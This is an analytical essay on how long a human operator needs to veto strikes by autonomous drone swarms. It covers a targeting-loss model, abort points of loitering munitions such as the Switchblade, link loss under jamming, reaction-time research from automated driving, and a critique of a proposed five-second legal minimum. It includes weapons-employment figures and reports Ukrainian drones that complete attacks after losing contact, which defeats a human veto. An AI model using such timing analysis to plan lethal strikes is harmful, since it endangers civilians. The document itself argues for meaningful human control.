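In the model, right and wrong targets are equally likely to leave, but people hurry when they know drones are hunting them, and a farmer loading a trailer may not. If the wrong targets stay where they are and the right ones stay for 15 seconds on average, a 10-second window leaves about 49 of the 95 right targets and all 5 wrong ones. The share of wrong targets among those still present rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent before the human has vetoed anything. Two wrong strikes then go ahead per 100 announcements instead of one, and with H at 20 the value of the 10-second window falls by about two-thirds. The model can also understate the value of waiting. If civilian cars drive through the scene while a dug-in gun stays put, some wrong targets leave during the window without a veto.

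The operator in the model also never vetoes a valid strike by mistake. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible combinations of truth, human perception and machine perception for weapons in which either the human or the software can block an attack. In one of them, the machine correctly identifies a target as legitimate, but the human wrongly believes it is protected and the attack doesn't happen. Right targets so outnumber wrong ones that an operator who wrongly vetoes one valid strike in ten stops more valid strikes than there are wrong targets to catch. With H at 10 and an average remaining dwell of 60 seconds, no window beats striking at once if the operator wrongly vetoes more than about one valid strike in four.

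That scheme has no entry for an operator who hasn't made up his mind, although under management by exception his silence permits the strike.

The error rate is also much harder to know than a single figure of 5 percent suggests. With H at 20 and an average remaining dwell of 60 seconds, the best window is 16 seconds if 5 percent of announced targets are wrong and about 22 seconds if 10 percent are. If only 1 percent are wrong, having no window is best, by a narrow margin. The rate could easily be 1 percent in a manufacturer's clear-weather test and 10 percent in a smoky village. Douer and Meyer (2018) face the same difficulty in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, which presents a more elaborate model of how much of an outcome the human causes when working with an automated weapon. They assume full knowledge of the human's and the machine's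 characteristics, and they leave out time. They warn that their results need caution where nobody can observe a system well enough to estimate its probabilities, and suggest varying the inputs to see which conclusions survive. Here, varying the inputs changes the best number of seconds, but waiting still loses more targets when they leave sooner.

Finally, the formula handles one announcement at a time. If three strikes share a 16-second window and the operator reviews them in turn, each gets a little over 5 seconds. Assuming each also has the three-second overhead, the catch rate drops from 74 percent to 30 percent. Giving each strike its own 16 seconds would restore the catch rate, but the last strike would have to wait 48 seconds. If such targets remain available for 60 seconds on average, 55 percent would be gone by then. A swarm's main advantage is that it can attack many targets at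 once, but a single operator's review time does not increase with the number of strikes.

A long window also lets the evidence behind the strike get old, which the formula leaves out. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulates two drones and a ground vehicle protecting a coast against intruding drones. The software treats a confirmed threat as valid for 10 seconds and a human authorisation as valid for 15, and it releases a mission only while both are valid. The researchers chose these values themselves, to allow for signals that arrive at different times while rejecting stale ones. If the operator takes more than 10 seconds, the sensors must confirm the threat again before the mission can be released.

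A strike swarm with a 16-second window would need a similar rule, and such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. In the simulation, a threat confirmed from a camera image that was already about two seconds old was still treated as valid for a full 10 seconds.

### Counting down while the drone flies

So far the drone has waited for the veto window to close before setting off, which wastes time when it has some way to fly. Rice (2022) notes that planners usually face a single window of target opportunity, into which everything from finding the target to engaging it has to fit. The countdown and the flight can overlap within that window if the drone sets off as soon as the software announces the strike and the operator can still call it off on the way.

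*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) studied 24 loitering munitions, which are expendable drones that circle an area and then dive into a target. Makers advertise many of them as having an abort or "wave-off" function, which the operator can use over a two-way datalink if the situation changes. The Israeli company IAI says an operator can abort an attack by its Harop and then attack again with the same munition. Bode and Watts caution that public information doesn't show how much control operators exercise in combat.

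In most of these weapons the operator has already approved the target, so an abort is a second check. In a swarm that strikes unless someone objects, an abort would be the only check, and the person deciding may be seeing the target for the first time. That person needs more time than an operator who chose the target and is watching for a pedestrian to walk into the frame.

The time saved by running the veto window during the flight depends on the flight time and the last abort point, which is the latest moment at which a cancellation still prevents the strike. If the flight takes F seconds and the last abort point is A seconds before impact, the operator has F − A seconds to cancel without delaying the strike. A window of w seconds delays the strike only if it is longer than that, and the delay is w − (F − A) seconds.

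AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* page lists a loiter speed of 113 kilometres an hour and a sprint speed of 185 for the American munition. At sprint speed it covers a kilometre in a little over 19 seconds. If the last abort point is 3 seconds before impact, the operator has about 16 seconds to veto the strike without delaying it. With an average remaining dwell of 60 seconds, a 16-second countdown before launch would lose 23 percent of the targets, while the same countdown during the flight would lose none beyond those lost to the flight time itself.

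The gain is larger still when H is 10 and the average stay is 15 seconds, where the model's best window had been zero. For a drone a kilometre away, the best window becomes the full 16 free seconds. The strike is still a poor prospect, because about 73 percent of such targets would leave during the flight unless the drone could follow them, but shortening the check would no longer reduce that share.

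Running the veto window during the munition's flight saves less time as the drone gets closer. From 500 metres, the munition arrives in just under 10 seconds, and the operator can use nearly 7 of them. A 16-second window therefore delays the strike by about 9 seconds, which loses 14 percent of targets if they stay available for 60 seconds on average. From 300 metres, the flight takes less than 6 seconds and leaves under 3 for the veto, which in the model is too little to catch anything.

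A very short flight leaves almost no time for a veto during the dive, which complicates Marzolf's case for keeping munitions overhead. However close the drone is, the time from announcement to impact can't be shorter than the veto window plus the time from the last abort point to impact, unless someone shortens the operator's check. A drone directly above the target has to wait for the operator, and each second of waiting delays the strike as much as a second of countdown on the ground.

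When the window runs in flight, the camera gets closer to the target, so the last part of the window offers the best view but the least time to act on it. The target's crew may also hear the drone coming and leave sooner.

### The last abort point

How late the operator can call off a drone depends partly on its speed and how sharply it can turn or stop. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* says the operator of the smaller Switchblade 300 can cancel an attack until a few seconds before impact. In ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), the manufacturer claims that operators can cancel "within seconds of impact" and then attack again on command. An operator who mistakenly vetoes a valid target may therefore lose half a minute instead of the target. Neither source gives an exact figure or says how often a late cancellation has worked,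 so the 3 seconds above is an assumption.

The simulation by Borghoff and colleagues gives a more precise figure, but for a slow quadcopter and a veto from an automatic safety board instead of a person. Flying at 5 metres a second, the drone stopped about 4 metres after the board intervened, a distance it covers in less than a second at that speed. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a drone flying at 20 metres a second with the same braking would need about 64 metres, and the veto would have to arrive more than 3 seconds before impact.

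The same experiments showed that a veto needs something to enforce it. In the first version, the drone's steering software also applied the safety board's verdict, and when the researchers simulated a compromised copy of that software, the veto prevented none of the collisions that copy caused. When they put an independent gate between the steering software and the autopilot, the veto prevented all of them. A human's abort command would be just as vulnerable if only the program that had chosen the wrong target could carry it out.

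The radio link usually fails before it is physically too late to stop the strike. Small drones tend to lose contact at low altitude near the target, where the operator's last look matters most. In *‘They cannot be jammed’*, a Ukrainian drone commander, Captain Yuriy Fedorenko, says that trees block the signal of an ordinary drone flying low unless a relay is nearby. Both armies also jam the frequencies that drones use.

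Ukrainian developers have responded by making drones that can finish the attack alone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a captured video feed in which a drone locks on to its target and carries on after the signal fails. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability* calls claims about similar videos somewhat overblown, and says they show an autopilot holding the drone on course once its command link has weakened or broken. Even this simpler version is enough to defeat a veto. RSIS (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that AI guidance has made the link unnecessary, which leaves Russian jammers with nothing to jam, but without a link the operator cannot reach the drone either.

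In the model, losing the link makes the moment of last contact the last abort point. *Ukraine is deploying new drones to target Russian armor beyond radio horizon* quotes a Ukrainian who says that new targeting modules let his side set up a strike from 3 kilometres away, at a height of 800 metres, and then do nothing more. At the Switchblade 600's sprint speed, 3 kilometres takes 58 seconds to fly. If that drone lost contact 3 kilometres out, as it descended, the last abort point would be 58 seconds before impact instead of 3, and an operator who spotted a school bus on someone else's video in the final half-minute could do nothing about it. If the drone set off from 5 kilometres away, he could abort only during the first 39 seconds, when the picture is at its worst.

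Engineers can keep the link working for longer. The system in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* lets operators switch among six radio bands to keep control and video during jamming. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to lose, and Fedorenko says pilots can fly them between the trees. Both methods move the last abort point closer to impact, which gives the operator more time without delaying the strike.

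The harm weight, H, also determines whether a drone that loses its link should attack or break off. If the link drops before the operator has looked at the target and 5 percent of targets are wrong, letting the drone attack is worth 0.45 of a correct strike when H is 10. When H is 20, the value is slightly negative, so the drone should break off.

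## How much time people need to react, understand and judge

The model's catch-rate curve was an assumption, but psychologists and road-safety researchers have timed people on tasks related to a veto. The times range from a quarter of a second to more than 20 seconds, depending on the task.

Suppose a swarm's software classifies a truck as a rocket launcher and announces a strike while the operator is watching another drone. His reaction time ends when he starts to respond. To regain situation awareness, he has to work out where the truck is, what is around it and where everything is heading. To judge the strike, he has to decide whether the truck is a launcher, whether anyone nearby is in danger and whether the software has made a mistake. These stages overlap, since he can start to doubt the software while still looking around the scene, but the time one takes is a poor guide to how long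 the others take.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking back control from automated cars and found that researchers use terms like reaction time, response time and takeover time inconsistently.

### Reacting to an alert

In a simple reaction test, a person presses one button as soon as a signal appears. In a choice reaction test, the correct button depends on the signal. *A behavioural dataset for studying individual differences in language skills* describes a simple test, in which people pressed a button whenever a triangle appeared, followed by a choice test, in which they pressed the left button for a star and the right one for a circle.

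Francis Galton, who measured simple reactions in the 19th century, reported times below 190 milliseconds for young people. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) report in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* that recent large studies have found slower times, partly because computers add delays. The earlier results cited in *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* range from 231 to 397 milliseconds. Choice reactions usually take one or two tenths of a second longer when there are only a few options, so most healthy adults still answer within about half a second.

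An operator who is looking at something else needs longer. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013) in which drivers busy with another task looked up about 0.5 seconds after a request to take over, had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3. The earlier 10-second example allows an operator one second to notice an alert and another to press the right control, which is consistent with these figures.

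Some car makers leave drivers less time than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars and found that, on average, one warned the driver 0.56 seconds before it left its lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver waiting for the warning might manage to press a button in that time, but one who was reading would barely have looked up.

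### Trading speed for accuracy

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews the evidence and describes the same pattern in insects, rodents and primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* gives the usual explanation that an accurate answer requires more information, which takes time to gather.

Additional looks at a target improve accuracy by less and less. Suppose each brief look at the truck gives the operator the right answer 70 percent of the time, whether or not it is a launcher, and he goes with the majority of his looks. He is right 70 percent of the time after one look, 78 percent after three, 84 percent after five and 87 percent after seven. This assumes that every look brings fresh information, which repeated looks at one blurred frame would not.

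People's slower decisions can be less accurate than their faster ones. In *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, people judged which way a field of dots was moving, and their mistakes took longer than their correct answers, even when the displays were equally difficult. A likely reason is that people spend longest on the cases that confuse them. An operator who is still undecided after 12 seconds may therefore be less reliable than one who decided in 5, although both would probably do worse with only 2.

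Much of this evidence comes from simple perceptual choices, such as judging the direction of the dots. Deciding whether a vehicle's behaviour fits a rocket crew or a farmer requires reasoning about causes. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports that its experiments were the first to explicitly study how time pressure affects such reasoning.

### Drivers who have to look up

Many experiments on automated driving have tested how quickly a distracted person can make sense of a changing scene. The driver reads or plays a game while the car drives itself, and then the car asks him to take over. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), he then has to regain awareness of the situation, interpret the request and get back on the controls. An operator who receives a veto alert while watching another drone has much the same tasks, except that his control is a button.

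Lu, Coster and de Winter studied the first of these tasks on its own. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars around them. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed cars on a view from above to show where the cars had been when the clip ended, and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster or the same speed.

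Longer clips produced better reconstructions, but how long they kept improving depended on the kind of information. People put cars in the right lanes about as well after 3 seconds as after longer clips. They stopped improving significantly at counting the cars after 7 seconds and at placing them accurately after 12. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving between 12 seconds and 20 seconds, the longest clip. The researchers' explanation is that people must find the cars before they can track them. This fits the eye-tracking data, in which participants glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on.

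In an earlier pilot study, seven other people pressed the spacebar once they felt they could safely take over. They generally thought 12 seconds was enough, and the shortest time anyone took was 3 seconds. In the main experiment, though, participants who said they had too little time did not do significantly worse than the others, so an operator's assurance that he had enough time is weak evidence that he did.

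These figures are optimistic in one respect. Participants stared at a cross for five seconds before each clip, with nothing else to think about, then watched clearly drawn cars that never changed lane or speed. They also had no decision to make.

In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) tested drivers who had actually been looking away. Participants in a driving simulator worked on a task inside the car for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. Then, 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard (a place where danger might emerge), a tone signalled them to take over. A fifth group drove the whole way themselves. The researchers tracked everyone's eyes to see who anticipated the danger.

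Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those who had 4 seconds. Distracted drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as the drivers in control. The researchers tested no times between 6 and 8 seconds, so the true minimum for these drivers may be somewhat below 8.

Vlakveld, van Nes and colleagues (2018), cited in *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), compared two groups of drivers who played a computer game on a tablet while the simulated car drove. Those who had 4 seconds to take over looked at 29 percent of the hidden hazards on their route, and those who had 6 seconds looked at 47 percent. The share they understood may have been lower, since people can look at a hazard without understanding it.

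Drivers find it easier to respond to a visible obstacle. Mok and colleagues (2015) gave drivers back control 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a lane closure marked by pylons. Three of the nine drivers who had 2 seconds hit the pylons, and nobody who had 5 or 8 seconds did. Most of these drivers had been watching the road, since they had no other task. A veto may resemble either experiment. If an ambulance's markings are in plain view and the operator is already watching, his task is closer to that of Mok's drivers. If he has been looking at another screen and has to notice a playground behind the supposed barracks, it is closer to that of Samuel's distracted drivers.

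### A contrary result and a harder task

Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control* that 6 seconds was sufficient, although others have found it too short. They gave 21 young drivers a warning 6 seconds before a hazard. During the automated part of the drive, the drivers played solitaire, read, took part in a mock phone call or did nothing. They spotted hazards about equally well after all four activities, with no statistically significant difference.

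That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support. The experiment compared drivers with and without a distraction, all of whom had handed control to the car. Nobody drove the whole way by hand, as Samuel's comparison group did, so the experiment could not show that 6 seconds restores full awareness. With only 21 people, a real difference between the activities could also easily have gone undetected.

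Tan and Zhang made the task harder in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness* and found that people needed longer. Thirty people played a number game on their phones while watching a video of a car driving itself towards a motorway exit. Between 6 and 60 seconds before the exit, a voice told them to take over. They pressed the spacebar to say they felt ready, which stopped the video. They then answered questions about the cars ahead, their own speed and the turn signals. The table gives the average share of questions they answered correctly at six of the twelve lead times.

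| Time before the exit | Perceiving what was there | Understanding what it meant | Knowing what to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 10 seconds | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| 16 seconds | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| 20 seconds | 78% | 69% | 69% |
| 30 seconds | 81% | 67% | 77% |
| 60 seconds | 80% | 56% | 66% |

Tan and Zhang conclude that overall awareness levels off after 16 to 30 seconds, roughly twice the 7 to 12 seconds Lu's participants took to learn the layout. They suggest their participants took longer because they had to put down a game and then make sense of several kinds of information.

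Perception improved and stayed high, but understanding didn't reliably improve with it. After Tan and Zhang adjusted for how early people pressed the spacebar, the longest lead times helped understanding a little. But people with 60 seconds could press long before the exit, when the other cars had yet to signal or move, and they chose to use only part of their time. An operator with a 30-second veto window could likewise glance at the truck, decide that it looks like a launcher and go back to the other drone.

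Tan and Zhang excluded 35 trials, about one in ten, in which the participant never answered and missed the exit. Awareness no longer mattered by then. An experiment on vetoes would have to count such trials as strikes, because leaving them out would make any veto window look safer than it is.

Practice probably shortens some of these times. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) report this effect for driving experience in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*. Most participants in the other experiments were students or young adults, so a trained operator might do better than the figures above suggest, at least on the kinds of scene he has trained on.

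### Seeing the danger and choosing the right response

The traffic in Lu's clips posed no threat, and people might take in a scene faster when something is plainly wrong. Lu, Happee and de Winter tested this with 32 people. In some clips, a car ahead braked to a halt in the participant's lane and a crash was imminent. In others, nothing happened. The clips with a hazard lasted 1, 3, 6 or 9 seconds. After each clip, the participant chose to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene as before.

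Participants rated the hazard clips as much more dangerous, and their pupils widened, but the hazard barely changed how well they knew the traffic around them, except in the 1-second clips, where it made them worse at placing the cars. By the end of the 1-second clips, only 10 percent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48 percent when there was none. Psychologists describe a similar "weapon focus effect" in eyewitnesses who stare at a robber's gun. With very little time, an operator might likewise stare at the supposed launcher and never look at the people beside it.

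People's decisions didn't follow their awareness closely. Given 3 to 9 seconds, they chose correctly about 95 percent of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75 to 80 percent of the time when there was one. Extending the time from 3 to 9 seconds hardly helped, presumably because the cars that blocked one side or the other became apparent only at the end of the clip. A longer veto window would also fail if the evidence against the strike appeared only at the last moment, for instance if a family came out of a house two seconds before impact.

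People also chose correctly without being able to describe the scene. In clips where steering right was the only way to avoid a crash, 31 percent of those who chose it later failed to place a car in the left lane, although that car was the reason not to steer left. Some may have forgotten the car, and others may have been lucky. In either case, testing what an operator remembers would be an imperfect way to judge whether his vetoes were good.

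The clip lengths also leave out some of the thinking time. Participants had up to 5 more seconds to choose after each clip ended, and took about 2 seconds on average. If the same were true of a veto, an operator who needed 7 seconds to see the layout would need about 9 to see it and choose, plus any link delay.

When uncertain, these drivers tended to brake. In three of the four kinds of hazard clip, steering would have avoided the crash, but the drivers chose to brake about 20 percent of the time. The researchers call this a reasonable precaution. Vetoing a strike is like braking, so the experiment gives some reason to expect uncertain operators to stop valid strikes. Automation bias makes operators more likely to let a strike go ahead, and driving experiments can't show which tendency would be stronger when the machine has already chosen.

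*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) gives a clearer reason to separate quick responses from considered ones. In its simulator experiment, drivers with better awareness looked at the road and switched off the automation sooner. How soon they consciously took control depended mainly on their spare capacity, the mental effort they had left over from other tasks, and awareness added little to the prediction. An operator supervising five drones may therefore answer an alert quickly but take longer to think about it, and a test of his reaction time would not reveal that delay.

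### How long designers give drivers

Car designers need a single number for much the same reason that swarm designers do. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds, and the one in *Highly automated driving* gave them 8. Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommended anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds, based on different drivers, traffic and definitions of a good result. One study recommended 10 seconds as both safe and efficient. In another, elderly participants preferred 45 seconds over 15.

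Liang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to start controlling the car deliberately, and that the recommended window was about 6 seconds longer in the cases where they could compare the two. They consider the extra time necessary to cover slower drivers and let people act without rushing. A window based only on the 2.65-second average would be less than a third of the recommended length.

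How long people take also depends on how long they have. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found drivers generally took longer to respond when they had more time, and then drove better. If operators with a 6-second veto window answered in 4 seconds on average, that would not prove that 4 seconds were enough, since they might have taken 9 with a longer window.

Far too much time may make drivers perform worse, though. Liang and colleagues describe a qualitative inverted U, without a fixed peak, in which results improve as drivers get more time than they need and then decline. A driver who receives a request long before anything happens may take it for a false alarm. If operators learned to put off looking, adding ten seconds to a veto window could lower the catch rate as well as lose targets.

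### What a veto adds

Vetoing a strike is harder than taking over a car in most ways, but it is easier in that the operator has to press one control and doesn't have to steer afterwards.

The drivers in these experiments knew what they were looking at, whereas an operator may have to judge from an infrared image, perhaps through dust, whether a truck seen from above is a launcher or is carrying pipes. Even trained American crews had this problem in 1991, when they saw Scud launchers but could not pick them out on their sensors.

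To estimate who will be nearby, the operator has to predict where people will be when the weapon lands, which is the skill that took Lu's participants longest. He has to judge people's speed as well as their position. If he misjudges the speed of an approaching car by 10 kilometres an hour and the munition takes 16 seconds to arrive, his estimate of the car's position will be off by about 44 metres. People indoors or under trees don't appear on the screen, so he may also need to know what kind of building he is looking at, or what time children leave a school.

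The operator also has to doubt a machine that is usually right. Suppose 5 of every 100 announced targets are wrong, and the operator judges each target correctly 70 percent of the time. If he vetoes every target that looks wrong to him, he will stop 3 or 4 of the 5 wrong strikes and 28 or 29 of the 95 right ones, so about eight of every nine vetoes will be mistakes. For half of his vetoes to be correct, he would have to judge targets correctly 95 percent of the time. Under the majority rule above, that takes 15 independent looks at the truck, while 5 looks would make him right 84 percent of the time. A commander who weighs a wrong strike heavily may accept many mistaken vetoes, but an operator who keeps finding out that the machine was right has good reason to stop objecting.

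The closest experiments to a real veto suggest how large the effects of time could be, but they don't establish how the catch rate rises with time. Cummings and Mitchell's operators had up to 30 seconds to veto wrong targets and still missed some. The researchers didn't compare shorter and longer windows, so their results don't show how many more errors another ten seconds would have prevented. Oestmann and colleagues (1988) varied how long radiologists could look for cancer in X-ray images. With a quarter of a second, the radiologists detected 70 percent of obvious cancers and 30 percent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 percent of the obvious cancers but still only 74 percent of the subtle ones, though extra time helped most with the subtle cases. The radiologists were experts reading still images, and no machine had marked possible cancers for them.

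### Why the average is the wrong guide

The average time people take to judge a strike would be a poor basis for a veto window, even if it were measured perfectly. Liang and colleagues report that drivers' takeover times are typically right-skewed, which means that most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Those few raise the average, but it is still far too short for them. Across 520 cases in the research literature, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, while the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases on real roads reported by four manufacturers, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average.

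Eriksson and Stanton criticise designers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) for working from the mean or the median (the time by which half of people have responded). Their review of earlier experiments found a median of about 2.5 seconds in urgent situations, but some drivers took up to 15 seconds. Stanton says in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that the challenge for designers is to accommodate the full range of response times.

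A high percentile does this better. The 95th percentile is the time by which 95 percent of people or decisions are finished. Suppose the time operators need to judge a strike has a median of 6 seconds and follows a right-skewed distribution called the lognormal, with a spread chosen for illustration.

| Effective window | Judgements finished in time |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds (the median) | 50% |
| 7.2 seconds (the average) | 62% |
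| 13 seconds | 90% |
| 16 seconds | 95% |
| 24 seconds | 99% |

An effective window set at the average judgement time of 7.2 seconds would cut off 38 percent of judgements before they were finished, and those strikes would go ahead unless the operator vetoed as a precaution. Covering 95 percent of judgements would take 16 seconds, more than twice as long. Adding the four seconds of overhead described earlier makes the nominal window 20 seconds. If targets stay for 60 seconds on average, lengthening the effective window from 7.2 to 16 seconds would lose about 14 percent of the targets still present at 7.2 seconds.

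The right percentile depends on how one weighs missed targets against wrong strikes. A swarm makes the choice harder. If an operator finishes 95 percent of his judgements in time and the swarm announces ten strikes, each with its own full window, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one strike will go ahead before he has finished judging it.

High percentiles are also much harder to measure than averages. Among 34 participants, the slowest two determine the 95th percentile, and a single sleepy person could move it by several seconds. The participants in most of these experiments were also young, healthy and aware that they were being tested. A percentile meant to protect people from the slow reactions of an operator at the end of a night shift has to be measured on tired operators.

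The measured time also depends on which decisions a researcher times. Wrong targets may well take longer to judge than right ones, because the operator has to notice what doesn't fit and then convince himself that the software has made a mistake. If they took twice as long, with a median of 12 seconds in the example above, the 16-second effective window that covers 95 percent of right targets would cover only about 68 percent of wrong ones. A designer who timed operators on every announcement would hardly notice this, since 95 in 100 of the timings would be for right targets.

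## Whether reaction-time data can justify five seconds or any other length

The driver experiments produced many different times, and none of them shows how long a veto window must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that presses Congress for AI laws, still proposed in 2026 that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. The group cites the research behind this figure, so each step of its argument can be checked against the source.

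### The five-second proposal

The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles and ships. Commanders could waive it when a mission required more speed, if Congress received notice. Defensive systems that have to fire at once would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article arguing for the same rule, gives as examples systems that protect a tank from an incoming rocket within milliseconds and guns that shoot down mortar rounds.

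ARI presents five seconds as a minimum, which the armed services could raise where there are many civilians or the target is hard to classify. It concedes that operators also need training, a display that explains the machine's recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. ARI also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before buying them. Each would come with a document listing its training data, its known failures and the uses it is unfit for.

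All this would need a new law. Current Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but ARI objects that nobody has specified what counts as judgment. ARI also complains that the Pentagon is adopting AI at "wartime speed" and Congress is not keeping up.

The exemption for defensive systems doesn't cover a swarm hunting time-sensitive targets, because its strikes are offensive. But the article describes five seconds as the default for engagements that are not time-critical, and a commander could argue that every fleeting target is time-critical or justifies a waiver. The rule might therefore be weakest in the strikes where the pressure to shorten the window is greatest.

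### Whether silence would block the strike

The proposal is unclear about what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. ARI calls its rule the "Human in the Loop Delay Minima", and it uses "in the loop" for systems that stop and wait for human approval. It also says the rule would make such systems the legal default. Both suggest management by consent. Yet the group says the five seconds are meant to preserve some possibility of intervention, which is what a veto does. The article requires only that five seconds pass between the machine's recommendation and the attack, so a swarm that waited five seconds and then fired without approval would comply.

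Under consent, a legal minimum of five seconds would stop an operator from approving a strike in one second without looking. He could still take 12 seconds if he needed them, because the drone would wait. Under exception, the same minimum would guarantee him only five seconds. Unless the designer chose to allow more, the strike would go ahead even if he was still thinking.

ARI opens its article with an invented scene in which a strike needs an officer's consent. A naval intelligence officer sees a recommendation to attack a fast boat, with a confidence score of 94 percent, and authorises the strike without time to ask what lies behind the other 6 percent. A compulsory pause would help her. If a swarm fires unless its operator objects, however, five seconds would have to be long enough for the operator to reach a judgement. Showing that requires much stronger evidence than showing that a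 pause helps.

The article starts the five seconds at the machine's recommendation, so link delays and the time to notice the alert use up part of them. With the four seconds of overhead in the earlier example, the operator would have one second to think. Giving him three seconds would require a nominal window of seven seconds, and giving him five would require nine.

### The evidence for three and seven seconds

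ARI bases its lower limit on an experiment in which Lu, Coster and de Winter showed people clips of motorway traffic. The group claims that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds, with diminishing gains after that.

The 3-second claim is roughly right if "minimal" means knowing which lanes the other cars are in. But the next shorter clip lasted 1 second, so the experiment can't show whether 2 seconds would have been enough.

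The 7-second claim fits only the counting of cars. Participants went on improving for longer at placing the cars and at judging their speed.

The clip lengths jumped from three seconds to seven, so none lasted five seconds, and ARI's figure is the midpoint. Its article places five seconds in the middle of the range where some judgement becomes possible, but its longer paper places it at the lower end. Neither description explains why the law should say five instead of four or seven. If understanding does improve substantially until seven seconds, that is a reason to set the minimum at seven.

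In Mok's study, five seconds was enough for drivers to avoid pylons in plain view, but in Samuel's, distracted drivers needed about eight seconds to anticipate hidden hazards. A single minimum could therefore be long enough for some vetoes and too short for others.

Diminishing gains alone don't determine how long the window should be, either, because that also depends on how many targets escape in each extra second and on the harm weight.

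### Ten seconds of old information

ARI sets its upper limit at ten seconds and says that waiting longer can have real drawbacks. It bases this on research in which people were worse at telling friend from enemy when the information they received was delayed by ten seconds. Nobody in that research had to wait ten seconds before acting.

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011) describes experiments by Bryant and Smith, who worked for a Canadian defence laboratory. In the second experiment, 24 volunteers, most of them laboratory staff or students, guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures appeared one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies, whom they could recognise by uniform, weapon, way of walking and whether the rifle was raised. They could also call up a map that showed friendly soldiers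 as blue dots. In two of the four rounds, the dots were ten seconds out of date.

The volunteers fired at more than 90 percent of the enemies in every round. With the outdated map they fired at significantly more friends, and telling them about the delay didn't help. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, so the map could show nobody at the spot where a friend was now standing.

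Bryant and Smith compared a ten-second delay only with no delay, and they call the ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary". A four-second delay might have done as much harm. They didn't analyse response times, because they couldn't separate the time people took to notice a figure from the time they took to identify it. Their delay also differs from ten seconds spent studying live video, which stays current while the operator thinks.

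Their result does matter for a veto window if the operator sees an old picture. Suppose a swarm sends one still image with each announcement and the operator studies it for ten seconds. By then, a car travelling at 10 metres a second is 100 metres from where the image shows it. That is a reason to send live video, whatever the length of the window.

Ten seconds has a second role in the argument that conflicts with the first. In its longer paper, ARI argues that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, an operator can't process a recommendation and override it in time. A five-second window is half that limit. Either the proposed minimum is too short for the judgement it is supposed to protect, or the claim is false and the group loses one of its main reasons for thinking that operators of fast weapons have no real control.

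### The Tornado shot down over Kuwait

The group's evidence for that claim is the British Tornado that an American Patriot battery shot down on 22 March 2003, killing both airmen. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot system received no answer to its coded query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and the crew fired in self-defence.

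ARI says that the operator had less than ten seconds from detecting the aircraft to the missile's impact. The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The two figures may start from different moments, but a one-minute decision is hard to fit into ten seconds that also include the missile's flight. The British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, so its figure is better supported. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give 15 seconds for the Patriot's veto in the same war, which is between the two figures.

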